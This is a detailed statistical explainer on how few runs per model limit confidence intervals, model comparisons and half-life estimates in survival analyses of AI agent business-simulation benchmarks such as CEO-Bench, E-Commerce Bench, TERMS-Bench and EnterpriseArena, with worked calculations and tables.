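where nᵢ runs are at risk at each failure time and dᵢ of them fail. For one failure among three runs, this is 0.444 × 1/6 = 0.074, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.27. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of 0.13 to 1.20. A probability can't exceed 1, so the upper end is impossible. The formula assumes that the errors follow a symmetrical bell curve, which can't be true this close to the limit.

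The log-log method keeps the interval between 0 and 1 by calculating it for ln(−ln S(t)), which can take any value, and then converting the ends back. On this scale the estimate is −0.90 with a standard error of 1.01, and the converted interval is 0.05 to 0.95. *Sample size calculations for single-arm survival studies* (2020) lists this among several transformations proposed because the normal approximation is poor in small samples. The method still assumes a normal distribution on the new scale, and three runs are too few to rely on that assumption.

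The exact binomial method of Clopper and Pearson uses no bell curve. Its lower end is the survival probability p at which two or more survivors out of three would have only a 2.5% chance:

3p² − 2p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.094.

Its upper end is the value at which two or fewer survivors would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.992.

The table compares the methods for three possible results (own calculations).

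| Runs alive on day 500 | Greenwood | Log-log | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 to 1.00 | undefined | 0.29 to 1.00 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.13 to 1.20 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 1 of 3 | −0.20 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.77 | 0.01 to 0.91 |

The first row applies to the three models with "500.0 ± 0.0". Greenwood's interval has zero width, while the exact interval extends down to 0.29. A model whose companies usually go bankrupt before day 500 could still have produced this result. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials*, a guide for studies in which a good drug may have no failures, warns against normal approximations in that case and recommends the exact method. It also notes that Greenwood's formula underestimates the variance. To show that a model has at least a 90% chance of reaching day 500, a tester would need 36 runs in a row without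 a bankruptcy (own calculation, from 0.025^(1/n) ≥ 0.9).

The exact binomial method needs every run to continue until the day in question or fail before it. In 2013, Michael Fay, Erica Brittain and Michael Proschan published the *beta product confidence procedure*, which also handles runs censored earlier. For each failure, the method uses a beta distribution, which takes values between 0 and 1, to describe the uncertainty about what share of the true survival curve remains, given the number of runs at risk just before the failure. It multiplies these distributions for all failures up to time t to get the upper end of the interval. The lower end includes one more factor, as if the next failure had come immediately after t. This is deliberately cautious, because nobody knows how far the true curve has fallen since the last failure.

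For two survivors out of three with no early censoring, the procedure gives 0.09 to 0.99, the same as the exact binomial method. If a software fault had stopped one of the two survivors on day 100, before the bankruptcy on day 134, only two runs would have been at risk when the bankruptcy came, and the interval would have widened to 0.01 to 0.99 (own calculation). *Nonparametric generalized fiducial inference for survival functions under censoring* (2017) used the beta product procedure and the Clopper–Pearson interval as its main comparisons because both maintain their coverage, although this tends to make their intervals wide.

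Each of these intervals applies to one day chosen in advance. If an analyst draws them along the whole curve, the true curve is quite likely to fall outside them somewhere. In a simulation with 200 cases, *Confidence bands in survival analysis* found that 95% limits for single time points contained the entire true curve only 38.8% of the time. A band that covers the whole curve must be wider. For three runs, the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov band extends 0.71 above and below the estimate. Claude Opus 4.8's band would run from 0.29 to 1 before its first failure on day 134, and from 0 to 1, which is every possible value, afterwards (own calculation).

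Medical researchers have this problem even with larger samples. *Cancer patient survival can be parametrized to improve trial precision* drew groups of 20 to 100 patients from large trials and estimated 12-month survival without assuming a particular survival curve. In 20–40% of the trial arms that measured overall survival, the estimates were uninformative because too few patients had died. Fitting a specific type of curve gave usable intervals, but their accuracy depends on whether survival follows that type of curve.

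Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs gives unreliable error bars when there are only three runs. For Claude Opus 4.8, this method gives 378 ± 195 days, or 183 to 573, although the restricted mean can't be more than 500. For the three models with no failures, it gives 500 ± 0. The method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points. They found that the error bars are usually far too small when there are few data points. Their paper deals with benchmarks made up of many questions, but the problem is more severe with three runs.

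### Comparing two models with the log-rank test

The *log-rank test* is the standard way to check whether two survival curves differ. At each failure time, it calculates how many failures each group would be expected to have if both groups had the same hazard. If one of six runs fails while each model has three at risk, each model's expected count is half a failure. The test sums the differences between observed and expected failures and divides the total by its standard error. Censored runs count as at risk until they stop, as in the Kaplan–Meier method.

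When two models have three runs each, the most lopsided result possible is that one fails in all three and the other survives all three. This happened in the early edition, where GLM 5.1 failed on days 101, 219 and 324, and Claude Opus 4.7 survived all 500 days in every run.

| Day of failure | At risk, GLM 5.1 | At risk, Claude Opus 4.7 | Expected failures, GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
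| 219 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 324 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

GLM 5.1 had 3 failures, 1.85 more than the 1.15 expected if the two models had the same survival curve. The variance is 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.19 = 0.68, so the gap is about 2.25 standard errors. If the curves were the same, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction would be about 0.025 under a normal approximation (two-sided p-value, own calculation). This would be statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

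A permutation test gives a different answer, an exact two-sided p-value of 0.10. If the models were equally reliable, all 20 ways of labeling three of the six runs "GLM 5.1" would be equally likely. One of them puts all three failures under GLM 5.1, and another puts them all under Claude Opus 4.7, so the p-value is 2/20. No result with three runs per model can give a smaller p-value, so this test cannot reach 0.05, however different the models are.

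| Runs per model | Ways to assign the labels | Lowest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 |

A fourth run per model would make a significant result possible for a single pair, but only if the two models' results did not overlap. With 16 models there are 120 pairs, and some will look different by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.0004. Any pair would need at least eight runs per model to meet that threshold (own calculations).

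Switching to another test doesn't remove the limit. Comparing survival only on day 500 means comparing two proportions, usually with Fisher's exact test, which also gives a p-value of 0.10 for three survivors against none. *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint* (2026) extends the beta product procedure to two groups and shows that its intervals agree with a version of Fisher's test when there is no censoring. For restricted means, *Studentized Permutation Method for Comparing Restricted Mean Survival Times* (2021) recommends permutation in small samples because the usual approximation gives intervals that are too narrow. But three runs against three allow only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the two-sided p-value from a permutation test can't be lower than 0.10 either.

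Most pairs have p-values well above the floor of 0.10. Claude Fable 5's restricted mean is about 168 days longer than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 8 of the 20 possible assignments would produce a gap at least as large, so the exact p-value is 0.40 (own calculation).

### What ranking the data support

Three runs per model are too few to rank the 16 models reliably by survival. A small difference, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, is almost no evidence that one model survives better than the other. Even if all three runs of one model survived and all three of another went bankrupt, the difference would be only suggestive by an exact test.

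The runs can still show that the models differ as a group. In the early edition, 10 of 30 runs reached day 500. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.7 each had three, Kimi K2.6 had two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had one, and the other five models had none. If all ten models had been equally likely to survive, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.7% of the time (own calculation, using all ways of distributing 10 survivors among 30 runs and measuring unevenness by the sum of the squared counts). The calculation assumes the bankruptcy counts are correct, including the one for Kimi K2.6, whose row has the error described above. If that model had only one survivor, the figure would be about 0.8%.

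So it is reasonable to conclude that some models were more likely to survive than others, and that models whose three runs all survived are probably more reliable than those with no surviving runs. The data don't show exactly how to divide the more reliable models from the less reliable ones. An analyst who had grouped the models in advance, for example by price or size, could compare more runs on each side. Choosing the groups after seeing which runs survived would make the difference look stronger than it is.

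Rankings by best run need even more care. For much of their analysis, Chen and colleagues select the run that ends with the most cash, or the longest run if all three went bankrupt. A model that goes bankrupt in two out of three runs on average has a 70% chance of surviving at least one of three runs (own calculation: 1 − (2/3)³). An agent that usually goes bankrupt can therefore have a longest survival of 500 days.

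Models that survive longer are also not necessarily better at running the business. In the early edition, Claude Opus 4.7 never went bankrupt, but its best run finished with only $389,959 of its original $1 million because it responded to setbacks by cutting spending. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt twice but made $21.3 million in its other run. Results depend on the software around the model too. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding programs Claude Code and Codex, both models took fewer turns per simulated day and did worse. Each row of the table therefore describes a model together with the program that runs it.

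Telling two similar models apart would take a much larger test. Suppose one model truly has a 2/3 chance of reaching day 500 and the other 1/3, as the estimates for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 suggest. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 0.05 level would require about 37 runs of each model (own calculation, from the standard formula for two proportions with a correction for small samples). If each run of Claude Opus 4.8 cost as much as its best one, $348, its 37 runs would cost about $13,000.

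## How uncertain a half-life is when few runs fail

The share of companies alive on day 500 doesn't measure how long an agent would last after that. If the hazard is constant, an analyst can estimate a half-life using both the failure days and the censored runs. But with one or two failures per model, a very wide range of half-lives fits the data.

### The likelihood with unfinished runs

Let λ (lambda) be the constant hazard per day, which is 1/θ in the earlier notation. The *likelihood* measures how probable the observed data are for each possible value of λ, and the best estimate is the value that makes it largest. The textbook chapter *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* builds the likelihood from one factor per run:

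- A run that failed on day t contributes λ exp(−λt), the probability of surviving to day t multiplied by the hazard at that point.
- A run censored on day c contributes exp(−λc), the probability of surviving at least that long.

The analyst therefore doesn't have to guess when a censored run would have failed. Claude Opus 4.8 had one bankruptcy on day 134 and two companies alive on day 500, so its likelihood is

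λ exp(−134λ) × exp(−500λ) × exp(−500λ) = λ exp(−1,134λ).

For d failures in a total exposure of T days, the same multiplication gives

L(λ) = λᵈ exp(−λT).

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives d/λ − T = 0, so the estimated hazard is d/T and

half-life = ln 2 × T/d.

This is the earlier rule of dividing exposure by failures, multiplied by ln 2. The individual failure days matter only through their effect on T. The table applies the formula to six models from the July results of Chen and colleagues, using the failure days worked out from their published averages. (All half-lives and intervals are our own calculations, and the method for the intervals follows below.)

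| Model | Failures | Exposure (days) | Estimated half-life (days) | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1,385 | 960 | 172 to 38,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1,134 | 786 | 141 to 31,000 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2 | 1,130 | 392 | 108 to 3,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 882 | 306 | 85 to 2,500 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 467 | 108 | 37 to 520 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | 1,500 | none | above 347 (one-sided) |

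The Kaplan–Meier method gives no median for Claude Opus 4.8, because its curve never falls below two thirds. The 786-day estimate lies well past the end of the simulation and depends on the hazard staying constant. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the Kaplan–Meier median is about 191 days, when the second company failed. The constant-hazard estimate is higher, at 306 days, because it also uses how long the surviving company lasted.

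### The chi-square interval

Fairbanks (1978), in *Two Sided Confidence Intervals for an Exponential Parameter*, traces much of the theory behind these intervals to Benjamin Epstein and Milton Sobel. The simplest case is a test in which the tester fixes the total exposure T in advance. Under a constant hazard, the number of failures then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of events that occur at a steady rate. Its mean is m = λT. As with the exact binomial interval, the 95% limits for m are the values at which d or more failures, or d or fewer, would have only a 2.5% chance. For one failure, the equations are

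1 − exp(−m) = 0.025, so m = 0.0253,

(1 + m) exp(−m) = 0.025, so m = 5.57.

The estimated half-life is ln 2 × T/m, where T is the total exposure and m is the number of failures. With one failure in Claude Opus 4.8's 1,134 days of exposure, the limits are 141 and 31,000 days. The upper limit is so high because an agent with a half-life of 31,000 days would still have a 2.5% chance of failing at least once in that much exposure, so a single failure could be bad luck.

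Reliability texts write the same interval with percentiles of the chi-square distribution, which are available in tables and spreadsheets. If χ²(p; k) is the value that a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom stays below with probability p, the interval runs from

2 ln 2 × T / χ²(0.975; 2d + 2) to 2 ln 2 × T / χ²(0.025; 2d).

Anyone who programs this formula can check it against the example in ReliaWiki's *Exponential Chi-Squared Reliability Demonstration Test*. A component has three failures in 2,000 hours, so the direct estimate of its mean life is 667 hours. The lower 90% limit is 299.36 hours, less than half of that estimate.

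The constant-hazard assumption adds almost no precision at day 500. Converting Claude Opus 4.8's limits into survival probabilities gives a range of 0.09 to 0.99 for S(500), the same to two decimals as the exact binomial interval, which doesn't use the failure day (own calculation). The assumption lets an analyst extend the curve past day 500, but it can't compensate for having so few failures.

#### How cautious the interval is

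A method is *conservative* if its intervals contain the true value more often than the stated 95%. Fairbanks shows that this coverage is at least 95% if the tester replaces each failed item immediately, or if the test ends at a preset total exposure. CEO-Bench meets neither condition, because it doesn't replace bankrupt companies and it stops each surviving run on day 500 instead of ending the test at a preset total exposure. Fairbanks notes that coverage results for this design are not easy to obtain.

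With only three runs, we can calculate directly how often the interval contains the true half-life. It does so 97.5% of the time if the true half-life is 500 days, 99% if it is 2,000 days, and at least 95% for any half-life (own calculation, summing the probabilities of all results whose interval misses the true value). So the interval is usually too wide for CEO-Bench, but not by enough to explain a range of 141 to 31,000 days.

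*Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* says that nobody has established an exact interval for a test with a fixed cutoff. But Abe and Iwasaki (2005), in *Exact and Approximate Inferences for an Exponential Mean*, describe one that a computer can find by trial and error. It asks how likely the test was to give an estimate at least as high as the observed one. For Claude Opus 4.8, this would happen if no run failed, or if exactly one failed on day 134 or later. The probability of this is

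3 exp(−1,134/θ) − 2 exp(−1,500/θ).

Setting this to 0.025 and then to 0.975 gives half-lives of 170 and 11,600 days.

Reliability engineers also disagree about how many degrees of freedom to use. Quanterion's *Confidence Bounds on the Mean Time Between Failure (MTBF)* compares four conventions and finds that the choice matters most when a test has few or no failures. The next table applies these four conventions and two other methods to Claude Opus 4.8 (own calculations).

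| Method | Lower limit (days) | Upper limit (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2d for both limits | 213 | 31,000 |
| 2d + 2 for the lower, 2d for the upper | 141 | 31,000 |
| 2d + 1 for both | 168 | 7,300 |
| 2d + 2 for both | 141 | 3,200 |
| Likelihood ratio | 179 | 13,800 |
| Exact | 170 | 11,600 |

The second row gives the version used in US military handbooks and in this report. The likelihood-ratio method keeps every half-life whose likelihood is at least 15% of the maximum. Sundberg (2000), in *Comparison of Confidence Procedures for Type I Censored Exponential Lifetimes*, calculated exact coverage for samples of up to 50 and found that a likelihood-based interval works almost perfectly.

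The lower limits in the table differ by a factor of about 1.5 and the upper limits by a factor of almost 10. An analyst with one failure can therefore say roughly how bad the agent might be, but has very little idea how good. The three runs share a random seed, so the intervals also leave out variation between simulated markets.

### When no run fails

All three of Qwen 3.7 Max's companies reached day 500. The likelihood is then exp(−1,500λ), which is largest when λ is zero, so the best estimate of the half-life is infinite. Abe and Iwasaki conclude that this case has no sensible single estimate.

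The data still rule out high hazards. The probability of no failures in an exposure of T days is exp(−λT), and this drops to 5% when

λT = ln 20 = 2.996.

Rounding 2.996 to 3 gives the *rule of three*: after zero failures, an analyst can be 95% confident that the hazard is below 3/T. The half-life is then at least ln 2 × T/3, or about 0.23 times the exposure. For Qwen 3.7 Max, the unrounded bound is

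0.693 × 1,500 / 2.996 = 347 days.

The bound is below 500 days, even though every run lasted that long, because a model with a shorter half-life could still survive all three runs by chance. With a half-life of 347 days, it would have a 37% chance of surviving each run and a 5% chance (0.37 cubed) of surviving all three. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 also had three survivors, so they have the same bound.

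The better-known form of the rule of three counts cases. If none of n cases fails, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. With three runs, that limit is 100%, which is useless. The exact limit on the chance of failing before day 500 is 63% (own calculation: 1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

The lower bound for a model with no failures can allow either 5% or 2.5% for error. Qwen 3.7 Max's bound is 347 days with 5% and 282 days with 2.5%, which is what the other models' intervals allow at each end. Fairbanks found that an earlier proposal by Epstein, which used 5% for zero failures and 2.5% at each end otherwise, could have less than 95% coverage. With three CEO-Bench runs, the coverage of this mixed rule falls to 92.5% if the true half-life is just under 347 days (own calculation). Abe and Iwasaki call the choice arguable and use the smaller allowance to match their other intervals. The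 347-day figure is a valid 95% bound for a model considered alone, but 282 days is consistent with a table that gives two-sided intervals for the other models.

When no run has failed, the data alone can't set an upper limit on the half-life, because a perfectly reliable agent would also have had no failures. The convention of using 2d + 2 degrees of freedom for both limits, which Quanterion follows in its software, gives an upper limit of about 41,000 days for Qwen 3.7 Max (own calculation). But any agent with a longer half-life than that would survive all three runs almost every time, and the interval would then miss the true value.

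### Precision depends on failures

Each end of the interval is the estimated half-life multiplied by a number that depends only on how many runs failed. The table below therefore also works for half-lives from other tests, as long as the hazard is constant (own calculations).

| Failures | Lower limit as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 39.5 |
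| 2 | 0.28 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 1.3 |

The table doesn't list the number of runs because precision depends on how many of them fail. Epstein and Sobel (1953) showed in *Life Testing* that, for certain distributions, an estimate from the first r response times in a group of n animals is as accurate as one from r animals that all respond. This result holds exactly when the test ends at a chosen number of failures, as in their design, but only approximately when it ends on a fixed day.

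Abe and Iwasaki show the effect of the cutoff by censoring the same ten invented lifetimes at three different times. With the cutoff at 0.3, only three items had failed, and the upper end of the exact interval for the mean was 11 times the lower end. With the cutoff at 1.5, eight had failed and the ratio was about 4. With the cutoff at 3.0, all ten had failed and the ratio was 3.6.

Beyond about 20 failures, precision improves slowly. The standard error of the logarithm of the half-life is roughly 1/√d, where d is the number of failures, so halving it takes four times as many failures. Estimating the half-life to within about 20% either way would take around 116 failures (own calculation: (1.96/ln 1.2)²), and none of the CEO-Bench models can have more than three.

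### How the assumed curve changes the answer

The intervals so far assume a constant hazard. The *Weibull distribution* is a common way to relax this assumption. Its survival function is

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)ᵏ),

where η (eta) sets the time scale and k is the *shape*. A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard, a shape above 1 gives a hazard that rises over time, and a shape below 1 gives one that falls.

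Suppose we know for certain that two thirds of an agent's runs survive to day 500. This fixes (500/η)ᵏ = ln 1.5. The median survival time is the point where (t/η)ᵏ = ln 2, and dividing one equation by the other gives

median = 500 × (ln 2/ln 1.5)^(1/k) = 500 × 1.71^(1/k).

| Shape | Hazard | Alive on day 100 | Alive on day 500 | Alive on day 1,500 | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | rises | 96% | 67% | 12% | 715 |
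| 1 | constant | 92% | 67% | 30% | 855 |
| 0.6 | falls | 86% | 67% | 46% | 1,222 |

(Own calculations. The constant-hazard figure is 855 here and 786 in the first table because the first estimate also uses the failure on day 134, while this one uses only the share alive on day 500.)

All three curves agree exactly on day 500, but by day 1,500 the share still alive is almost four times as large with the falling hazard as with the rising one. The medians range from 0.84 to 1.43 times the constant-hazard figure. That range is narrow compared with the interval from one failure, but about as wide as the interval from 50. Once a test has 50 failures, the choice of curve matters as much as the sampling error, and the usual interval doesn't account for that choice.

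NIST's *Likelihood ratio tests* describes a standard way to test whether the Weibull shape differs from 1, the value that gives a constant hazard. The analyst fits the curve with a free shape, fits it again with the shape fixed at 1, and compares the two likelihoods. The test statistic is twice the difference in their logarithms, and if it is above 3.84, the analyst rejects a constant hazard at the 0.05 level. For Claude Opus 4.8, the best-fitting shape is 0.88 and the test statistic is 0.02. By the same test, the data are compatible with any shape from about 0.06 to 3.5 (own calculations). That range includes a hazard that falls steeply after the first few days and one that climbs steeply throughout, so failing to reject a constant hazard is not evidence that the hazard is constant.

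The lower bound on the half-life of a model with no failures also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Qwen 3.7 Max's bound of 347 days rises to 392 days with a shape of 1.5 and falls to 272 days with a shape of 0.6 (own calculation).

More 500-day runs would narrow down the shape of the survival curve up to day 500, but wouldn't show whether that shape continues afterwards. A company might become safer once it has built up cash, or more fragile as competitors improve. Any half-life longer than the cutoff is therefore partly a forecast, and a report should give the assumed curve alongside it. The share of runs alive on day 500 and the restricted mean up to that day can be estimated without this assumption.

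### Adding earlier knowledge with a prior

STAT COE's *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice* (2017), a guide for defense test programs, recommends Bayesian analysis for small data sets because conventional methods give wide intervals, and no estimate when there are no failures. Analysts express what they know about the hazard before the test as a probability distribution, the *prior*. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the *posterior*, which describes what they know after the test.

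The usual prior for a constant hazard is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bλ). Multiplying it by the likelihood gives

λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bλ) × λᵈ exp(−λT) = λᵃ⁺ᵈ⁻¹ exp(−(b + T)λ).

The posterior is another gamma distribution, with *a* + *d* in place of *a* and *b* + *T* in place of *b*. The prior therefore works like an earlier test with *a* failures in *b* days of exposure.

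NIST lists three ways to choose a and b. The most credible is to use failures and exposure from earlier tests of the same system, or of one that the analyst believes is equally reliable. Alternatively, a group of engineers can agree on a middle value and on a low value that they are 95% sure the system will exceed. The weakest option is to set a to 1 and use only the middle value. If the engineers express that value as a half-life, b is the half-life in days. A guess of 500 days then counts as one failure in 500 days of exposure.

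The table shows how three such guesses change the posterior median of the half-life. The last column is for a hypothetical test with 20 failures and an estimated half-life of 500 days (own calculations).

| Guessed half-life (days) | Claude Opus 4.8, 1 failure | Qwen 3.7 Max, 0 failures | Test with 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 510 | 1,600 | 487 |
| 500 | 675 | 2,000 | 501 |
| 5,000 | 2,530 | 6,500 | 652 |

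Changing the prior guess of the half-life fifty-fold changes the estimate by a third when there are 20 failures, but by a factor of five when there is only one. For Qwen 3.7 Max, the posterior median is exactly the guess plus the 1,500 days of exposure, so each day added to the guess adds a day to the estimate.

The strength of the prior matters too. Suppose the engineers still guess 500 days but are also 95% sure that the half-life is above about 212 days, which corresponds to a = 3 and b = 1,929. With the same runs, Qwen 3.7 Max's posterior median falls from 2,000 days to 889, and Claude Opus 4.8's falls from 675 to 578 (own calculations).

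Bayesian intervals are often much narrower. With the weak prior and a guess of 500 days, Claude Opus 4.8's 95% interval is 200 to 4,700 days instead of 141 to 31,000. The upper end is lower because the prior adds a second failure that nobody observed. For Qwen 3.7 Max, the prior supplies the only failure, so the interval's upper end comes from the prior rather than the test.

A prior is easier to justify when it comes from real earlier data. In the same July results, Claude Opus 4.7 had one failure in 1,243 days of exposure. If an analyst assumed the two models were equally reliable, Claude Opus 4.8's posterior median would be about 980 days, with an interval of 300–6,800 days. NIST suggests halving the weight of earlier data that the analyst doesn't fully trust, which here widens the interval to 260–11,300 days (own calculations). However, equal reliability is a strong assumption, because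 developers release new models expecting them to behave differently.

A prior may still be useful when a decision can't wait for more runs. *A Bayesian Zero-Failure (BAZE) Reliability Demonstration Testing Procedure* uses one to plan tests of safety components in nuclear reactors, where the tester hopes to see no failures. For agents, an analyst should at least report the result under several priors, along with the interval from the likelihood alone.

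### Planning the number and length of runs

With twenty failures, a tester could estimate the half-life to within a factor of about 1.6 either way. If a model's half-life is 500 days, half of its 500-day runs fail, so the tester would need about 40 runs to see 20 failures. At $348 each, the cost of Claude Opus 4.8's best run, the API fees would be near $14,000. The total would probably be lower because runs end early when the company goes bankrupt, and it would be about $10,000 if each simulated day cost the same (own calculations).

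Forty runs give 20 failures on average, but the chance of getting fewer is 44%, and a tester needs 48 runs for a 90% chance of at least 20 failures (own calculations from the binomial distribution).

Would fewer, longer runs be cheaper? The next table compares run lengths for the same model.

| Length of run (days) | Share of runs that fail | Runs for 20 failures on average | Expected total exposure (days) |
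|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29% | 68 | 14,400 |
| 500 | 50% | 40 | 14,400 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 27 | 14,400 |
| 2,000 | 94% | 21 | 14,400 |

(Own calculations: the share that fails is 1 − 2^(−length/500).)

The last column doesn't change because, under a constant hazard, a failure takes θ days of exposure on average, however the tester divides those days into runs. If cost is proportional to simulated days, run length doesn't affect the expected cost of observing a given number of failures. The exposure needed rises in proportion to the model's half-life. With a half-life of 5,000 days, observing 20 failures would take about 299 runs of 500 days and cost roughly $100,000 (own calculation, at 70 cents a day).

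*Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* explains that testing more items than the required number of failures shortens a laboratory test but takes more items and test stands. If 40 runs advanced through the simulation together and the test ended at the twentieth failure, it would last 491 simulated days on average. Running 20 until all had failed would take 2,595 days on average and be no more precise (own calculations). Epstein, in *Truncated Life Tests in the Exponential Case*, gives formulas for the expected number of failures and the expected waiting time in tests that end at a set number of failures or a set time, whichever comes first.

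Agent runs can go on in parallel, so many runs of moderate length usually finish sooner than a few long ones. But longer runs show what happens later. A thousand runs of 250 days would give a very precise estimate of the hazard over the first 250 days but no evidence about day 600. Testing whether an agent can keep a business going for two years requires some runs that last two years.

A longer simulation may also change how the agent behaves. Chen and colleagues say Claude Opus 4.8 turned to "harvesting" after its early growth, and its company ended up with no customers. That may be a sensible plan for a business that closes on day 500, but it would be a poor one for a 2,000-day simulation. They also tried a 50-day version, telling agents to maximize their cash over that period, and every model they tested finished with less than it started with. A tester who changes the length should therefore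 treat the result as a new test and not pool its failures with those from 500-day runs.

One practical design for a tester with a fixed budget is to set a total number of simulated days and keep starting new runs until they are used up. The last runs will be censored, but the likelihood accounts for this. For this design, Fairbanks guarantees at least 95% coverage if the hazard is constant. The tester should choose the total before seeing any results, because stopping after a long stretch without failures would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

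## Other business simulations: what their summary figures do with unfinished runs

Few published tests give the day each run stopped. Most give one or two summary figures per model, such as a bankruptcy rate or an average run length, and an analyst has to know how each figure counts the runs that didn't fail. Four business simulations from 2026 each use a different figure.

### How the runs end

In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents managed up to four online stores for 365 simulated days, starting with ¥100,000. Each of the 18 models had five runs. A run stops early if it reaches 4,000 turns, or about 11 per simulated day (own calculation), where a turn is one reply from the model with all its tool calls. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the year in 432 turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628, so this cap probably mattered much less than the message cap in Vending-Bench. A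 run also ends early if the model goes three turns without calling a tool. If the business still had money at that point, the run would be censored.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, which mainly tests price negotiation. One version chains 50 negotiations into a session. The agent starts with $100 and pays about $11 in operating costs per period, and the session ends if its cash falls below zero.

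*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents EnterpriseArena, where the agent is the finance chief of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash and has to keep the company solvent for 132 months. CEO Arena, the market of eight competing companies described earlier, runs for 500 days.

| Test | Results per model | Normal end | Survival figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Commerce Bench | 5 | day 365 | number of bankrupt runs |
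| TERMS-Bench | 4 | period 50 | share surviving, median period of ruin |
| EnterpriseArena | 5 (nominally) | month 132 | share surviving, average run length |
| CEO Arena | 24 | day 500 | bankruptcy rate |

In E-Commerce Bench, four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their runs. Fan and colleagues include those runs in each model's average year-end assets. This is right for measuring money, since a bankrupt run has a definite final balance and excluding it would overstate how well the failing models did. But, as with Vending-Bench 2, an average balance can hide bankruptcies, so readers also need the bankruptcy count. The other 14 models survived all five of their runs, which gives each an exact binomial interval of 48% to 100% for the chance of surviving the year (own calculation).

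### The median among failed runs

Zhang and colleagues report the median period of ruin among the sessions that went bankrupt. Five of the seven models had no bankruptcies, so those models have no median. Each model ran four sessions. Grok 4.20 survived 75% of them, so its median of 47 comes from one session. GPT-4o mini survived 50%, so its median of 30 comes from two.

This statistic leaves out every censored run, so it can get worse when a model improves. In an invented example, an old and a new model each have five runs with a cutoff at day 365. The new model matches the old one except that it reaches the cutoff in the two runs where the old model failed latest.

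| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure days | 100, 200, 260, 320 | 100, 200 |
| Runs censored at day 365 | 1 | 3 |
| Share surviving | 20% | 60% |
| Median among failed runs | 230 | 150 |
| Mean run length | 249 | 279 |
| Kaplan–Meier median | 260 | not reached |

The new model does at least as well on every day of the test, but its median time to failure among failed runs is 80 days shorter, because the two late failures became survivals and only the early failures still count. The new model is ahead on the other three figures, though the cutoff limits the gap in mean run length to 30 days. Under a constant hazard, the estimated half-life would more than double, from 216 days to 483.

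In the TERMS-Bench results, the median among failed runs happens to rank Grok 4.20 and GPT-4o mini in the same order as their survival shares. Zhang and colleagues print the two figures side by side, so a careful reader won't mistake 47, the median for Grok 4.20's failed runs, for its typical lifetime. Grok 4.20's Kaplan–Meier estimate never falls below 0.75, so the test gives no median survival time for it. For GPT-4o mini, S(t) reaches one half at the later of its two failures. If the median of 30 is the midpoint of the two, the later one came between period 30 and period 50.

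The published figures are enough for a constant-hazard estimate:

- Grok 4.20: 3 × 50 + 47 = 197 periods and one failure, for a half-life of 137 periods (95% interval 25 to 5,400).
- GPT-4o mini: 2 × 50 + 2 × 30 = 160 periods and two failures, for a half-life of 55 periods (95% interval 15 to 460).

(Own calculations with the chi-square interval.) The intervals overlap almost completely, so four sessions can't show which of the two lasts longer.

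In an earlier version of the test, agents started with $50,000 and paid no operating costs, and all of them survived. Zhang and colleagues then made the conditions harsher. This produces more failures from the same number of runs, but the resulting half-life applies only to the harsher conditions.

### Average run length in EnterpriseArena

Han and colleagues report the share of runs that survived all 132 months, and an average run length that includes the runs that ended early in bankruptcy.

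| Model | Survived | Average run length (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 63 |
| Five other models | 0% | 38 to 50 |

For the five models at the bottom of the table, the average is the ordinary mean time to failure, because every run failed. For the others it is a restricted mean, like the "mean survival days" in CEO-Bench. Qwen3.5-9B's average of 117 months comes from four runs that reached the end, which the simulator appears to record as 131 months each, and one that failed around month 61 (own calculation: 5 × 117 − 4 × 131).

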